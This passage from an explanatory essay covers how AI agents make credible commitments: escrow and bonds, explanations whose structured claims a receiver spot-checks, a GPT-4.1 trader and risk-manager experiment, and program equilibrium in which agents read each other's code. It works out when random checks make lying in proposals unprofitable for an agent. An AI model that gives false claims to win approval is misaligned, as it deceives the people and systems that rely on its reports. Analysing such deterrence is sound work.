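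For the homeowner, mediation would be like an escrow service that holds her advance and releases it as the work proceeds. A contract could require a builder who cheats to pay her 4, which would have the same effect as the bond. Both arrangements need someone who can enforce them, but she would not have to believe the builder's agent.

### Explanations that someone can check

Agents often give reasons for their proposals, and the receiver can check some of these reasons. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), an agent attaches a short text and a few structured claims to its proposal. The receiver checks a random sample of the claims against shared rules. An agent that lies gains *V* if its proposal succeeds and loses *L* if a check catches it, which happens with probability *p*. If lies and honest explanations take the same effort to write, honesty is at least as good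 for the agent as lying when *p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*.

In the partnership game, *V* is 4. If the penalty is also 4, checks must catch half of all lies. If it is 12, they need to catch only a quarter, and if there is no penalty they must catch every one. The requirement falls if a convincing lie costs more to produce than the truth. (The paper's formula has these two writing costs the wrong way round, so that an expensive lie appears harder to deter.)

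Bańka and Chudziak tested the arrangement with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader who proposes deals and a risk manager who approves them. When proposals were close to the permitted limits, the manager approved far fewer of them if the trader gave no structured claims. The share of bad deals that the manager approved stayed low however often it checked. But the rules required the manager to reject borderline proposals that came without such claims, and the borderline cases all complied with the limits. The experiment therefore penalized silence by design, and it shows less about whether explanations can separate honest traders from dishonest ones.

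The builder's agent could usefully say that he has six workers and no unpaid debts, because the homeowner can check both. Such claims are no longer cheap talk, even if she checks only a few of them. If the agent says that the builder intends to finish the job, that is still cheap talk, however well the agent explains his reasons.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software allows a more complete check, because one program can read another's source code before choosing an action. Tennenholtz introduced the idea of *program equilibrium* in 2004. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, each player submits a program of this kind, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

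In Susan and Roberto's joint project, where each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, this makes cooperation possible in a single meeting.

1. Both submit a program that works hard if the other program is identical to it, and slacks otherwise.
2. Each program finds an exact copy of itself, so both work hard and get 7.
3. If Susan submits anything else, Roberto's program slacks. The most that she can then get is 6, so she has no reason to change.

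Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because programs that slack regardless of what they read also form an equilibrium. Transparency does solve the problem of mimics, which ruined Robson's secret handshake, because a mimic that copies the whole program also copies its behavior.

Exact matching is fragile, since two cooperative programs that differ by a single character would slack against each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes FairBot, a more flexible program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Because this method is hard to use in practice, the paper also proposes using language models to interpret other agents' code approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for such games, including some that analyse the opponent's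 code and adapt to it.

Disclosing code is not cheap talk, because the program determines what the agent does. This holds only if the chooser can verify that the program she has read is the one that will run. A language model is much harder to read than Susan's program, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters as well as its instructions. An agent could still hand a decision to a short program that others can understand, such as one that returns a deposit if the work is late. This would commit the agent to returning the deposit, but the builder could still fail to turn up.
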